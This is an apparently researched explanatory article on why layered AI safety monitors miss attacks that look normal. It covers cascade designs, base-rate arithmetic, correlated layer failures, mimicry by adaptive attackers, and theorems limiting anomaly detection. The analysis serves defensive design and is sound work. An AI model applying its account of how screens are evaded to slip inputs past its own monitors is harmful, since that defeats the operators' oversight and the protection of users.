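# How attacks that look normal defeat anomaly screens in layered AI safeguards

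## Anomaly screens, signature classifiers and the traffic neither examines

Companies that offer AI models to the public place automatic safeguards between the model and its users. A safeguard scores what a user sends or what the model is about to reply, then releases or blocks it. Many safeguards have more than one layer because a detector good enough to rely on is often too slow or too expensive to run on every message. A cheaper detector checks all the traffic and passes the suspicious part to a stronger one. Network security engineers built systems like this long before today's chatbots, for intrusion detection, which is the monitoring of computers and networks for signs of attack. Most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

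Layering saves a great deal of computing, but it means most traffic gets only one lightweight check. An attacker who can make a harmful input pass that check as normal never has to get past the stronger one. How much this matters depends on how the lightweight check works and on what the operator concludes when it raises no alarm.

### Two kinds of detector

A signature classifier is a detector built from known attacks. In its oldest form it is a list of fixed patterns. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US standards institute NIST (2007), gives the example of an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe", a sign of a known piece of malware. A rule that searches for this name will always find it, but will miss the same file renamed "freepics2.exe". Such rules are usually precise, but not always. Sen and Mehtab (2020), in *Machine Learning Applications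 in Misuse and Anomaly Detection*, point out that a rule against repeated failed logins also catches legitimate users who have forgotten their passwords.

An anomaly screen models normal inputs and flags those that depart from them. In the NIST guide's example, a profile records that web traffic takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and the system alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. Such a screen can detect attacks nobody has seen before, because an infected machine that starts sending large numbers of e-mails stands out whatever the malware is. But a harmless monthly maintenance file transfer also stands out if none took place while the system was building its profile, and an attack that stays within the profile raises no alarm. Sen and Mehtab write that a broad definition of normal lets attacks in, while a narrow one produces a flood of false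 alarms.

Both anomaly screens and signature classifiers exist for chatbots, where the typical attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes signature classifiers trained on labelled prompts, some using word statistics and some using BERT, a pre-trained language model. Its main experiment tests a known weakness of signature classifiers, which is detecting kinds of jailbreak absent from their training data. It trains the classifier on all but one kind of jailbreak, tests it on the kind left out, and repeats this for each kind.

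*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes an anomaly screen called MTK. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a set of numbers called activations. MTK compares these, layer by layer, with the activations of a fixed bank of harmless prompts and records how the ranking of the nearest neighbours changes from layer to layer. An outlier detector, trained only on harmless prompts, then flags any prompt whose sequence of changes is unusual. As in the network case, a harmless prompt unlike anything in the bank may set off an alarm.

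The two types differ in what the detector models, and writers have often confused them. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2020), in *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods*, found that earlier surveys had classed some machine-learning classifiers as anomaly detectors although they could recognise only the classes they had learned. Under their definition, which is the useful one here, a detector that learns from labelled attacks is a signature classifier, however flexible its method.

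### How to score a detector

Most detectors score each input and flag those that score above a threshold set by the operator. Recall is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold generally raises both, though one may stay the same. On Llama2-7B, a small, older open model, MTK reached 95% recall with a 5% false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts.

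Whether a detector's recall and false-positive rate are good enough depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Suppose 100 of a million inputs are attacks. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 95 of the attacks, along with about 50,000 harmless inputs. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate but catch no attacks, which is why Molina-Coronado and colleagues advise against reporting accuracy.

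AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random attack from a test set above a random benign input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In a comparison with seven other defences, MTK had the best AUROC in 31 of 40 pairings of a model with a type of attack. A detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the one threshold an operator uses, and AUROC describes only the attacks in the test set.

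That second limit matters because real attackers can be adaptive, changing their attacks in response to the defence. The natural method against a monitor is mimicry, which means shaping an attack so that it stays harmful but the monitor scores it as normal. Recall measured on a fixed collection of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to recall against someone who knows the detector is there. MTK's developers did run attacks designed with their detector in mind, and report a recall of 0.85 on Vicuna-7B, another small model.

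### Four ways to combine them

Anomaly screens and signature classifiers each miss attacks the other might catch, so designers have combined them for decades. Sen and Mehtab list three arrangements, which run the two detectors in parallel or in series in either order. A rule that both detectors must agree should be added to the list. The arrangements differ in what it takes to stop an input and in which inputs leave the system without further checks.

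| Arrangement | Condition for stopping an input | Inputs that receive no further examination |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly screen first | The screen flags it and the signature classifier then recognises it | Every input the screen leaves unflagged, with no comparison against known attacks |
| Signature classifier first | The classifier recognises it, or the screen flags it afterwards | Recognised attacks, which the system stops at once; inputs that pass both checks |
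| Parallel, either can block | At least one detector flags it | Inputs that neither flags, after both have checked them |
| Both must agree | Both detectors flag it | Inputs that neither flags, and inputs that only one flags, released despite the alarm |

The first row is a serial cascade, in which the second layer receives only what the first layer flags. *A serial combination of anomaly and misuse IDSes applied to HTTP traffic* (Tombini, Debar and colleagues, 2004) proposed this order for web servers, with a third category for events that are neither known attacks nor known to be safe. Designers usually choose this order to reduce false alarms. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequential Hybrid Model* (2019), the signature stage checks whether an anomaly is really an intrusion and sorts the confirmed ones into categories.

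When a signature classifier must confirm whatever an anomaly screen flags, the system loses the ability to catch new attacks, which is the main reason for having the screen. Sen and Mehtab describe a system called ADAM that raises no alarm for a pattern unless its signature stage classifies the pattern as an attack. A new kind of attack may well trip the anomaly screen in such a system, but it matches no known signature, so the system raises no alarm. A known attack that looks normal also gets through, because it never reaches the signature stage that would have recognised it. The system can therefore catch only attacks that are both unusual and already known.

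Putting the signature classifier first avoids this. *Hybrid IDS Using Signature-Based and Anomaly-Based Detection* (Boutassetta, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical order in network security, in which the system flags a match at once and forwards everything else to the anomaly detector. Every input that gets through has then passed two different kinds of check. However, the operator has to run the anomaly detector on nearly all traffic and accept its false alarms.

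If both detectors judge the same input and neither changes its threshold, the four arrangements reduce to two rules. Signature-first and parallel blocking stop every input that at least one detector would flag. Anomaly-first, in ADAM's strict form, and mutual agreement stop only the inputs that both would flag. The arrangements within each pair differ in how much computation they need and in what the operator can find out later. When both detectors run on every input, the logs contain the signature classifier's verdict on inputs that the screen passed, so the operator can count the disagreements. The anomaly-first cascade has no such verdicts because the classifier never runs on those inputs.

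The serial form also limits the system's recall to that of the screen. If the screen flags 90 of 100 attacks, the second stage can stop at most 90, however accurate it is.

Designers have tried to get around the ceiling. Molina-Coronado and colleagues describe a scheme that sends the anomaly screen's unflagged records to a signature classifier and its flagged records to a second anomaly detector. They say it needs the most processing of the hybrids, because it analyses every record twice. *HydroJEV* (2026), on attacks and faults in water networks, compares two cascades. In the first, a benign verdict from the fast screen is final. In the second, that verdict counts only if another detector agrees, and all remaining cases go to a language model for review. This requires agreement for release, the reverse of the rule in the table's last row, so it makes the system stricter rather than more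 lenient.

### The unflagged-is-benign assumption

A screen gives each input *x* a score *s(x)* and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold *t*. The unflagged-is-benign assumption is the design choice to treat every unflagged input as harmless and examine it no further. This choice is part of the system around the screen, so a system can use the same screen and threshold without making the assumption if a second detector checks the inputs that the screen passes.

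People use the assumption for three purposes, and it can be sound for one and unsound for another. The most basic is deciding to let an input through. An operator who expects some attacks among the released inputs can still defend that decision by arguing that finding them would take more effort than the harm justifies. This is ordinary practice for minor harms, but the same reasoning may fail for a rare attack with very grave consequences, even if very few attacks are missed.

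Few alarms do not establish that there were few attacks, though the operator sometimes also claims that they do. The screen would raise few alarms if attacks were rare, but also if attackers had learned to avoid it, and nobody has examined the traffic it did not flag to find out which is true.

The remaining use is as a label for later training. Unflagged inputs become examples of normal behaviour, and errors accumulate. The NIST guide describes how an attacker can exploit systems that keep updating their profile, starting with small amounts of malicious activity and increasing them slowly enough that each increase becomes part of the profile. Sen and Mehtab add more generally that a detector learns to treat attacks left in its training data as normal, so it raises no alert when they recur. They suggest cleaning the data with up-to-date signature detection or with a vote among several anomaly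 detectors. Signature detection removes known attacks, which are probably not the ones that got past an adaptive screen.

### Why designers accept it

The most obvious reason for not running a stronger detector on every exchange is cost, since the detector is often a large language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one cascade in which only about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage. The saving comes entirely from the nine tenths that the second stage never receives, so rechecking any of that traffic would reduce it.

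A slow second check on every message would also make it harder to start replies quickly and stream them word by word, as chatbot users expect. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys current safeguards, reports that both were design requirements for Anthropic's earlier output classifier.

In the invented example above, blocking every flagged input would mean refusing about 50,000 harmless ones to stop 95 attacks. A second stage that clears most of those 50,000 makes the system tolerable to use. It also allows a lower threshold in the first stage, because a false alarm now only triggers a second check. A lower threshold leaves fewer attacks unflagged, so in this respect a cascade can be safer than the same screen used alone to block.

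Designers can tune how much traffic reaches the later stages of a layered guard. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes GuardChain, a chatbot guard that applies fixed patterns first, then a light classifier, then a larger model for prompts the classifier cannot classify with confidence. Each stage can block, allow or escalate. When the developers narrowed the range of scores treated as uncertain, fewer prompts went to the larger model and the guard missed more attacks.

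### Trained classifiers in the first position

Like many cascades now in use, GuardChain has no anomaly screen. *Exstill* describes three of them. Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) and escalates what the probe flags. Google's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model. To guard against biological misuse, OpenAI runs a fast classifier that sorts by topic, then a reasoning model that judges whether users may see the response.

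A first stage trained on labelled examples is a signature classifier, even though it fills the anomaly screen's role and alone determines which inputs get a closer examination. The assumption that unflagged inputs are benign applies to it in full. An attack has to resemble normal traffic to get past an anomaly screen, but it can look very strange and still get past a trained classifier, as long as it doesn't resemble the harmful examples in the training set. Experiments on anomaly screens are therefore good evidence about what happens when the only check before release fails, but weaker evidence about how easily an attacker can make a trained classifier fail.

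## What an unflagged result says about an input

If a screen flags a higher share of attacks than of harmless inputs, an input it doesn't flag is less likely to be an attack than it was before screening. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Attacks make up a share *b* of all inputs and the screen misses 1 − *r* of them, so missed attacks are *b*(1 − *r*) of the traffic. Harmless inputs that raise no alarm are (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) of it. Dividing the missed attacks by everything unflagged gives

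P(attack, given no alarm) = *b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

Before screening, the odds that an input is an attack are *b* to 1 − *b*. An unflagged result multiplies these odds by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). If the screen flags attacks and harmless inputs at the same rate, the multiplier is 1 and an unflagged result gives no information about whether the input is an attack.

### A million requests

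In the earlier invented example, 100 of a million requests are attacks, and the screen has a 5% false-positive rate. About 950,000 harmless requests pass unflagged. At 95% recall, 5 attacks also pass, so an unflagged request has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of being an attack. A request picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance, so the screen cuts the risk by a factor of 19.

Now suppose attackers learn what the screen treats as normal and its recall falls to 10%, while the harmless traffic stays the same. Ninety attacks now pass, eighteen times as many as before. An unflagged request has about a 1 in 10,600 chance of being an attack, hardly better than before screening. Yet the benign share of unflagged traffic has dropped by less than a hundredth of a percentage point and is still above 99.99%.

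If a screen missed all 100 attacks, 99.989% of the traffic it passed would still be benign. The benign share of unflagged traffic therefore mostly reflects how rare attacks are. An operator can truthfully say that almost everything the screen passes is harmless, whether it stops nearly every attack or hardly any.

The number of flagged requests gives little warning that recall has dropped. Out of one million requests, the screen flags about 50,090 at 95% recall and about 50,005 at 10%. If harmless requests trigger the screen independently of one another, chance typically moves the count by about 220 from one million requests to the next, which hides a drop of 85. A second layer that picks out the real attacks would make the change visible, because confirmed attacks would fall from about 94 to about 10. But ten confirmed attacks could mean 100 attempts at 10% recall or about 11 at 95%. Distinguishing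 these cases requires evidence from outside the flagged traffic, such as a random sample of the requests the screen let through.

Some summary measures do reflect the loss. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes one called intrusion detection capability, which measures how much the detector's verdict reduces uncertainty about whether an input is an attack, as a share of the original uncertainty. In the example, it falls from about 26% to 0.2%. But calculating it requires the screen's recall against current attacks, which the operator doesn't know.

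### Axelsson's argument about false alarms

The best-known use of this arithmetic in computer security concerns flagged inputs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each affect ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are hostile. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

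Axelsson then calculated what share of the alarms would be real. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds are real. At 70% recall, 58% still are. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real even with perfect recall, and Axelsson expected everyone to ignore the alarms by then. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms. The anomaly detectors whose published results he compared had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

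In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) holds that the warning still applies, and recent measurements on AI agents support this. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions have hijacked it. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions and a threshold chosen to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, it raised about 12 false alerts for every real one. If it also caught 80% of new attacks, roughly one unflagged session in 200 would be a hijack. Unflagged traffic is as free of attacks as in the million-request example only when attacks are equally rare.

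Axelsson also calculated the probability that an unflagged event is harmless, and wrote that the result "raises no cause for concern". This is correct for a single event, because under his assumptions the probability is close to 1 whatever the detector's recall. For the same reason, the high probability doesn't show that the detector catches attacks. Axelsson did consider recall, using 70% as a target, but his conclusion leads designers to focus on reducing false alarms.

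Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce false alarms, but as Axelsson notes, it also lowers recall. How far recall falls depends on how much the scores of attacks and harmless inputs overlap. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the example screen has 95% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. If the operator raises the threshold until half of all alarms are real, recall falls to about 21%. The screen then raises about 42 alarms per million requests, few enough for one person to investigate, but it misses about 79 of the 100 attacks.

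In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested four detectors with strict thresholds, set to flag 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. Of 800 prompts from automated attacks on Vicuna-7B, two of the detectors blocked none, one blocked 7 and one blocked 30. A separate guard model, which classifies prompts and replies against a safety policy, blocked 786. Looser thresholds might have caught more, but these detectors had passed a reasonable false-alarm test and still blocked almost none of the attack prompts.

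In a cascade, the second layer clears the screen's false alarms, but doing so takes computation, so there is still pressure to flag fewer inputs. When attacks are rare, the share of traffic sent to the second layer is almost exactly the screen's false-positive rate. On the same bell curves, cutting that share from 5% to 1% saves four fifths of the second layer's work but lowers the screen's recall from 95% to about 83%, so about 17 of every 100 attacks pass the screen instead of 5.

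### Recall in a serial cascade

A serial cascade stops only the attacks that both layers flag, so its recall is the first layer's recall multiplied by the second layer's recall on the attacks that reach it. If the second layer catches 99% of those, the system in the example catches 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of all attacks. When the first layer's recall falls to 10%, the system catches 0.10 × 0.99, or about 10%.

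The product is exact only if the second figure describes the attacks that reach the second layer. A developer who instead measures each layer separately on a standard test set and multiplies the results must also assume that the layers' verdicts are independent of each other once the true class of an item is known. *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy* (2025) states this assumption for a two-level image detector. Attackers who adapt to the screen can easily break this assumption. The attacks the screen still flags may be mostly clumsy ones, which the second layer easily recognises. The second layer's recall on the attacks it receives could then be very high even though the whole system stops only one attack in ten.

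Engineers who build cascades to find faces in photographs make the early stages very lenient because the stages' detection rates multiply. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives the example of 15 stages, each of which keeps 99.5% of faces and discards only half of everything else. The full cascade still finds about 93% of faces and wrongly accepts about 3 in 100,000 other image regions. But small losses at each stage add up quickly. In an example from *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017), ten stages with 95% recall each have an overall recall of about 60%.

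The same advice applies to a safeguard, but an attacker can study the first layer and lower its recall on purpose. A face detector's recall measured during development has a good chance of holding in use, because the faces in a photograph do not change in response to the detector.

### Running both layers on everything

A parallel arrangement misses only the attacks that both layers miss, so its recall is at least as high as that of its better layer. The table extends the example under three assumptions: the second layer has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on any traffic, the layers err independently, and attackers have adapted only to the screen.

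| Arrangement | Attacks that pass, screen recall 95% | Attacks that pass, screen recall 10% | Harmless requests blocked | Requests the second layer examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 5 | 90 | about 50,000 | none |
| Serial cascade | about 6 | about 90 | about 500 | about 50,000 |
| Parallel, either can block | fewer than 1 | about 1 | about 59,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Second layer alone | 1 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

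When the screen fails, the parallel system lets through about one attack for every 90 that the cascade lets through. But its second layer has to examine twenty times as many requests, and the system blocks more than a hundred times as many harmless ones. Most of those false alarms come from the screen. An operator able to run the second layer on every request might therefore do better to let that layer decide alone, since the screen prevents at most one further attack per million requests and blocks almost 50,000 more harmless ones.

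Combining safeguards can also cause more false alarms than testing each one separately would suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards and tested them on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When the safeguards were run separately, 60% of the prompts were refused under at least one of them, but the combined system refused 83%. Two of the seven work by changing the prompt or the instructions around it, and in combination they caused refusals that neither caused on its own. These prompts are much harder to judge than ordinary traffic, and the model refused 8% of them even without safeguards.

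### When miss rates multiply

The entries "fewer than 1" and "about 1" in the parallel row come from multiplying the layers' miss rates, for instance 5% × 1% = 0.05%. This calculation is the usual argument for having several layers, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it holds only if the layers fail independently. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and both layers catch every easy attack and miss every hard one. Each layer then has a 10% miss rate. Multiplying their miss rates gives 1% of attacks passing both, but the true figure is 10%, because the second layer catches none of the attacks that the first one misses.

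Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and a correlation *ρ* between the layers' misses, the share of attacks that pass both is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

The simple product is the case where *ρ* is zero. For rare misses the extra term can easily be the larger of the two.

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago when they ran several versions of a program side by side for safety. As *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

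Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they run tend to miss the same actions. The test used 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both judges, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Errors overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Combining one of the judges with a layer of 174 fixed text patterns worked better. The patterns alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and the judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

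This favours pairing detectors that work in different ways, with some reservations. Yang's statistical tests found no correlation between the patterns and the judges but could not establish independence. On a set of risky code from another team, where every layer missed most cases, the advantage of pairing with the patterns was much smaller. A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to its contribution. An additional set of patterns cut the pattern layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the combined judges already caught every case it added.

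In Yang's test, no attacker adapted to the checks. The formula treats attacks as draws from a fixed population, but an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that every layer misses. Such inputs may make up only 1% of a test set and still be easy to find. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the difference by attacking six of their safeguards separately and then as a combined system, leaving out the guard model because it stopped nearly everything. Attacks on the separate safeguards got past all six for 47% of the harmful requests. Attacks on the combined system succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the strongest of the six on its own.

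## Formal limits on detecting attacks made to look normal

The examples above used an assumed recall of 10% against attackers who have adapted. Whether an attacker can push recall that low depends on what the screen's score measures and which harmful inputs exist. Several researchers have worked out how well any detector could do, including one that knows normal traffic perfectly. Their theorems rest on different assumptions, which determine how far each applies to a working safeguard.

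### Rarity and harm

A standard anomaly screen estimates the probability *p(x)* of each input *x* among harmless inputs and gives a high score when *p(x)* is low. Screens such as MTK do not estimate *p(x)* directly, but they also score distance from normal. These scores measure rarity rather than harm. A pasted page of medieval Latin is rare but harmless, while a harmful request phrased like an ordinary customer's question may not be rare.

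A designer who also knew *q(x)*, the probability that an attacker would send *x*, could build a better test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test with the highest recall at a given false-positive rate flags the inputs with the largest ratio *q(x)*/*p(x)*. An anomaly screen has no estimate of *q(x)*, so it flags the inputs with the lowest *p(x)*. This is the same test if *q(x)* is equal everywhere, meaning that attackers spread their attacks evenly over everything they could send. A screen that models only normal data therefore still relies on an assumption about where attacks lie, and an adaptive attacker, who chooses where they lie, has an incentive to make that assumption false.

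The meaning of "evenly" also depends on how the designer describes the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examined how probability densities change when the same data are expressed in different coordinates. Suppose a screen looks only at the length of a prompt, and the density of harmless prompts is five times as high at 100 characters as at 1,000. Switching to a logarithmic scale multiplies the density at each length by an amount proportional to that length. The density is then twice as high at 1,000 characters as at 100, so the screen now rates the longer prompt as more normal. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that even a perfect density model detects anomalies only under strong assumptions that designers usually leave unstated.

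*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) gives a further reason to doubt that attacks on security systems will be rare inputs. A sophisticated intruder can watch legitimate users for a while and then copy what they do most often. In the paper's example, harmless users send three possible inputs 6%, 9% and 85% of the time. With false positives limited to 10%, a screen can flag one of the two rare inputs but not both. If the attacker sends the same three inputs 1%, 2% and 97% of the time, flagging the rarest catches 1% of attacks and flagging the next rarest catches 2%. Flagging the rarest input is then the worse choice, although neither is much use.

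### When evasion is possible

An input is harmful here if it gets a harmful result from the system behind the screen. Evasion is possible exactly when at least one harmful input *x* has a score *s(x)* at or below the threshold *t*. This condition does not include the base rate, test-set recall or AUROC, which describe how often things happen in some collection of inputs. An attacker needs only one input that works, and may be able to reuse it until somebody notices.

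Both parts of the condition have to hold for the same input, because an attack that passes the screen still fails if the model refuses the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore report block rates and attack success separately. In their experiments, the language model that graded the replies refused to grade 240 of 8,003, and at least 152 of those came from successful attacks. Counting these ungraded replies as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

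An operator can try to rule out evasion by lowering the threshold until the screen flags every harmful input, or by training the model to refuse the harmful inputs that still pass. How many harmless inputs the lower threshold also flags depends on whether harmful and harmless inputs overlap. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no test can separate two sources perfectly if one sometimes produces inputs that the other also produces. If the sources never overlap, a screen that computes *p(x)* exactly can be perfect, because every attack has probability zero among harmless inputs. Some overlap seems likely with chatbots. A student and a would-be poisoner might ask the same question about a chemical, and then no test on the text alone can tell them apart.

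### A worked example with shifting scores

Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer collects known attacks, whose scores follow a bell curve of the same width with mean 3. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless inputs and about 91% of these attacks. The developer publishes the AUROC, which is about 0.98. Attackers then rework their attacks to lower their scores, while the screen, the threshold and the harmless traffic stay the same.

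| Mean score of attacks | Recall at a threshold of 1.645 | AUROC measured on these attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the developer's test set) | about 91% | about 0.98 |
| 1 | about 26% | about 0.76 |
| 0 | 5% | 0.50 |
| −1 | about 0.4% | about 0.24 |

When the attacks' mean score falls to 0, the screen flags them only as often as harmless inputs, but the published AUROC is still 0.98 because the developer measured it on the old attacks. To restore 91% recall against attacks with a mean score of 1, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about −0.36, which would flag 64% of harmless inputs.

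The last row describes attacks that look more normal than normal traffic does. Some designers try to catch these by also flagging inputs whose probability is suspiciously high. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs, so seeing it would be a good reason for suspicion. Zhang and colleagues note that one such test, which measures how far an input's log-probability lies from the average, does no better than chance when attacks and harmless inputs have the same distribution of log-probabilities. An attacker who matches normal scores defeats both this test and screens that flag only improbable inputs.

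The example assumes that the attacker can move the scores. Wagner and Soto's study of mimicry against an intrusion detector was an early demonstration that this can be done to a real system, but experiments are needed to measure how far the scores move and how much of the attack's effect remains.

### Screens that know normal traffic exactly

To test mathematically whether a better model of normal traffic would solve the problem, El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe detection as a game in which the operator has a perfect model. The operator knows *p(x)* exactly and decides which inputs to flag, within a limit on false positives. The attacker knows the operator's decision and can then send any input.

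If the screen always gives the same verdict on the same input, it catches no attacks. The limit on false positives forces it to pass at least one input, and the attacker sends that one every time. A screen that flags at random does best by giving every input that harmless users ever send the same chance of being flagged, equal to the permitted false-positive rate. With a 5% limit, it catches 5% of attacks. El-Yaniv and Nisenson call this rule "practically worthless" because it ignores everything about those inputs.

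This result assumes that any input serves the attacker's purpose. Real attacks must also cause harm, and that restriction can make detection possible again. In the three-input example, suppose only the two rare inputs are harmful. A screen with fixed verdicts still fails, because it can flag only one of them and the attacker sends the other. But a screen that flags each harmful input with probability two thirds has a false-positive rate of exactly 10% and catches two thirds of attacks.

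El-Yaniv and Nisenson solved a general version in which the attacks must stay at least a set distance from normal traffic. They measure the distance by the average of log(*q*/*p*) over the attacks, which is large when attackers use inputs that harmless users seldom send. For a given distance, they can calculate the best possible strategy and the recall it guarantees. They also show that flagging the rarest inputs first is the best worst-case rule for screens with fixed verdicts, provided that the attacker's options include enough attacks on rare inputs. This partly justifies the usual design, but an operator who relies on it has to know that harmful inputs lie at a distance from harmless ones. The operator cannot learn this from a sample of normal traffic, because it depends on the model being guarded.

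Zhang and colleagues prove a related limit that doesn't depend on an attacker. They consider tests for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from some source other than the normal one. Each test gives one input at a time a single numerical score, and it may use exact knowledge of *p(x)*, the distribution of normal inputs. For any such test, there are other sources of inputs on which recall equals the false-positive rate at every threshold. The proof assumes that the score does not fully determine the input. Practical scores easily meet this condition because they compress a long text or a large image into one number.

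The proof changes which inputs get each score while keeping the share of inputs at each score the same. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered around the origin in a round, bell-shaped cloud, where the probability of a point depends only on its distance from the centre. Moving every point onto the diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre collapses the cloud into a line. The change is obvious on a plot, but every point keeps its old score, so a screen based on probability flags the moved points exactly as often as the originals.

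The theorem shows that every test has a blind spot, but different tests can have different ones. For example, checking whether a point's two coordinates are equal would detect every point on the line. The theorem doesn't imply that the inputs in a blind spot are harmful or easy to find. It also covers only tests that judge each input alone, so an operator who examines many inputs from one account together might recognise a pattern that no single input reveals. A developer's claim to detect "anomalies" therefore means little unless it specifies which ones.

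Real screens also have to estimate *p(x)*, and small errors can have large effects. Models trained on photographs of clothing have assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. Zhang and colleagues think estimation error is the most likely cause, and show that a very small error could be enough. In their example, there are a million equally probable normal images and 100 outliers that should have probability zero. If a model wrongly spreads one ten-thousandth of the total probability evenly across the outliers, each becomes more probable than any normal image. The model's average log-probability on normal images changes only from −13.8155 to −13.8156, so a check of how well it fits normal data would almost certainly not detect the error.

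A model that fits normal data better is not guaranteed to detect anomalies better. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained image generator as the true source of normal images, so they knew its probabilities exactly. Using these probabilities to detect photographs of celebrities as anomalies gave an AUROC of 0.96. A second model, only partly trained to imitate the first, reached 0.98 because its errors happened to push the scores of the generated images and the photographs further apart.

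### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that for one well-studied kind of attack, the difference in difficulty between noticing a manipulated input and handling it correctly is smaller than many researchers had assumed. This weakens one argument for putting a separate detector in front of a model, which is that detection should be easier. An adversarial example here is an input, such as a photograph, that an attacker has altered by at most a distance ε to make a classifier mislabel it. A detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a photograph if it labels the original correctly and, for every alteration within ε, either rejects the result or still labels it correctly.

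Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is at least as robust at distance ε/2. The classifier uses the detector's label when there is one. If the detector rejects an altered photograph, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for a photograph that the detector accepts, and uses that photograph's label. The search always succeeds because the original, which the detector accepts, lies within ε/2. Any photograph the search finds is at most ε from the original, and within that distance a robust detector correctly labels every photograph it accepts. Tramèr also proved a converse, that anyone with a classifier robust at ε/2 can build a detector robust at ε.

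The search may take an impractical amount of computation, so the theorem does not provide a usable classifier. Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attack in a setting where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr thought the 12 claims were more likely to be wrong than to be unnoticed breakthroughs, mainly because most of the teams had tested against fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones. Other researchers had already broken several of the detectors.

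Tramèr's argument could still fail if unlimited computation made robust classification much easier. He knew of no method for doing this, and cited evidence that robust classification is limited by a lack of training data. Results with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem closely. A certified detector reached 37% accuracy at one distance, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that distance.

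Tramèr's theorem is harder to apply to chatbots. The proof requires a measure of distance in which the direct route between two inputs is never longer than a detour, and it assumes that every altered input started from a clean one with a known correct label. Someone rewriting a prompt can change any number of words, and there may be no clean original. The theorem therefore sets no limit on the recall of a prompt screen. His evidence that results on fixed attacks can mislead, even in a field with precise definitions of success, still applies to chatbots.

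### Screens with less computing power than the model

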